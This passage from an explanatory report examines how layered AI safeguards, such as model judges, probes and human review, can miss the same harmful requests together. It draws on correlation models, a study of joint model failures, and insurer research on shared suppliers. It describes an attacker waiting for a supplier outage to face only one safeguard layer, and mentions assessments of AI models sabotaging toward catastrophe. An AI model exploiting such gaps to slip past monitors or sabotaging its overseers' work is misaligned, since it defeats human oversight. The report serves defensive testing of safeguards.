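The correlation of 0.2 comes from finance, where Basel II uses 0.12 to 0.24 for most loans to companies. A bank's loans all face the same economy in a given year. For a stack, the shared factor would have to be something that affects many requests at once, such as a new jailbreak technique spreading online. To estimate the correlation, a developer would have to compare miss rates across many such conditions, which neither Yang nor Alotaibi and Ahmed set out to do.

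A correlation measured across individual requests has a different meaning, because the shared factor is then how hard each request is. For Opus and Haiku in Yang's tests, the correlation in a Gaussian model is about 0.72. With that correlation, the formula predicts that each judge would miss more than 99% of dangerous actions at the one-in-1,000 level of difficulty.

The 2.1% figure is also correct only if the two layers fail independently once conditions are fixed. If some requests are harder than others within the same bad conditions, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory suggests, more than 2.1% of requests in those conditions will get past both layers. The maximum is 15%, which would occur if both layers missed exactly the same requests.

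Assuming that layers fail independently also makes extra layers look very effective. Five layers that each miss 15% of requests in bad conditions would all miss the same request only 0.007% of the time, but this calculation doesn't hold if the bad condition is a common shock that makes the layers fail together.

The Federal Reserve and OCC warned banks in 2011 that picking an extreme point on a modelled distribution may not be cautious if the distribution is wrong. A developer should use the formula to see how much the correlation matters, and test the safeguards together under stress to measure how they perform.

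### A test with conflicting instructions

*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) measures how one kind of stress affects groups of language models. The study, which the website Future Shock published in August, covers question answering, not safeguards.

The first stage used existing results for 395 models on 27,842 questions. Zinner measured how much more often two models failed together than their separate failure rates would predict. The median pair scored 0.498, where zero means no excess. Zinner then fitted a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. After this adjustment, the median correlation between two models' failures was −0.018, so difficulty explained nearly all of the typical pair's overlap.

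A second stage tested ten models on 1,500 new questions. After the adjustment, a small correlation of 0.068 remained between models from different families, with an interval from 0.039 to 0.093. In both stages, grouping models by the questions they failed hardly matched grouping them by developer. Zinner therefore warns against treating the number of vendors as the number of independent models, but adds that the result doesn't make the vendor irrelevant.

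The adjustment can hide mistakes that all models share, which matters for safeguards, because it infers a question's difficulty from how many models fail it. If every model had learned the same mistake from the same web pages, the question would look hard, and the adjustment would remove the shared mistake along with ordinary difficulty. A result near zero therefore means that most pairs share little beyond what models in general share, but all of them could still have a common weakness.

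Zinner then stress-tested the models. Severe conflicts between instructions raised joint failure 4.3-fold (interval 3.4 to 5.9). Milder disturbances had much less effect. When models received the same wrong evidence, joint errors rose modestly in an older group of models, though Zinner rates the data behind that result as degraded. In a newer group, the interval included no change. Milder misleading instructions had no clear effect in either group.

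The 4.3-fold increase doesn't by itself show that the models' failures became more dependent, because two independent models that each fail 2.1 times as often under stress would also fail together about 4.3 times as often. A developer who repeats the test on safeguards should also record each safeguard's own miss rate to check this explanation.

Zinner says that the result doesn't show how common such conflicts are in real use, that the study covers a limited set of models, and that it isn't a rule for deployment. The first stage compared only 3,253 of the 77,815 possible pairs of models, because the others had too few suitable results in common. Other researchers also can't reproduce the original model calls from the published data.

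### Shared suppliers and similar designs

Companies that use several AI products may depend on the same few suppliers without knowing it. *The AI resilience challenge*, published by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen in November 2026, distinguishes two ways such products can fail together (summarised in Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience*, 2026). Concentration risk comes from a shared supplier, model or piece of infrastructure, so one outage affects many companies. Correlation risk comes from similar data, assumptions or decision logic, which can make separate products give the same wrong answer while running normally.

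In a stack of safeguards, concentration is the kind of common cause that engineers represent with a beta factor. Correlation is closer to shared difficulty, and switching suppliers may not reduce it.

*Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) describes a study based on interviews with 36 Zurich executives and 14 outside specialists. Insurers have a particular reason to care about simultaneous failures, because they rely on their customers not all making claims at once. The study's example of a shared dependency is the faulty security update that disabled about 8.5 million computers in 2024, an outage with no direct connection to AI. The researchers didn't measure how often AI systems fail together or what this costs, so the study gives a plausible warning but no rate that a developer could use.

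Zurich's practical advice, which is easier to apply, is that companies trace their dependencies beyond direct suppliers and test whether they can override AI decisions or switch to an alternative during a disruption.

### Stress tests for a stack

The table suggests how a developer could turn these practices into tests.

| Stress | What the tester does | Why several layers might miss together |
|---|---|---|
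| Unfamiliar language | Translates harmful requests and runs them through every layer | None of the layers reads the language well |
| Conflicting instructions | Adds text that contradicts the instructions given to the model and its judges | The conflict confuses every layer that is a language model |
| Changed model version | Replaces one model and repeats the whole test | The new version misses cases that only the old one caught |
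| Lost supplier | Cuts off access to one company's models | Several layers run on them |
| No human reviewers | Leaves every request for review unanswered | The software runs the action anyway |

In Yang's results, miss rates varied greatly between model versions, and GPT-5.5's apparent advantage depended on human review, so it is worth testing what happens when the model version changes or reviewers are missing.

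Even rare supplier outages can matter. Suppose three independent layers miss 10%, 5% and 2% of harmful requests, so their joint miss rate is 0.01%. The second and third layers use the same supplier, and the software lets requests through when a layer doesn't respond. During an outage, only the first layer works, and the joint miss rate is 10%. If the supplier is down 0.1% of the time, outages add another 0.01%, which doubles the overall rate. An attacker who waits for an outage faces only the 10% miss rate of the first layer. The developer can prevent these extra misses by making the software block requests when a layer doesn't respond, but then nobody can use the system during an outage.

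In each test, the developer should run the same requests with and without the stress and record every layer's result. The developer can then see whether the joint miss rate rose because each layer missed more requests or because the layers' misses overlapped more. For effective challenge, someone outside the team that built the safeguards should choose some of the stresses and have the authority to delay a release if the stack fails.

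### What developers and official bodies report

OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum argue for layering safeguards but don't say how often all the layers miss the same attack. The papers from Anthropic and Google that test probes alongside other safeguards don't report this rate either.

The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI comes somewhat closer to a stress test. Developers who sign it agree to make their safety measures robust to adversarial pressure and to allow a margin for uncertainty about how well those measures work. A developer could use the joint miss rate under stress to set that margin, but the code doesn't require developers to estimate that rate.

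Risk reports have tended to express their judgements in words. In a pilot report from October 2025, Anthropic combined several arguments about its models' behaviour, their abilities and its own monitoring. It concluded that the risk of a model's sabotage contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. The independent evaluator METR reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion, although it disputed some of the reasoning. A conclusion that rests on several arguments is weaker if one mistaken assumption could undermine more than one of them. Banks face the same problem when they assess the aggregate risk from their models.
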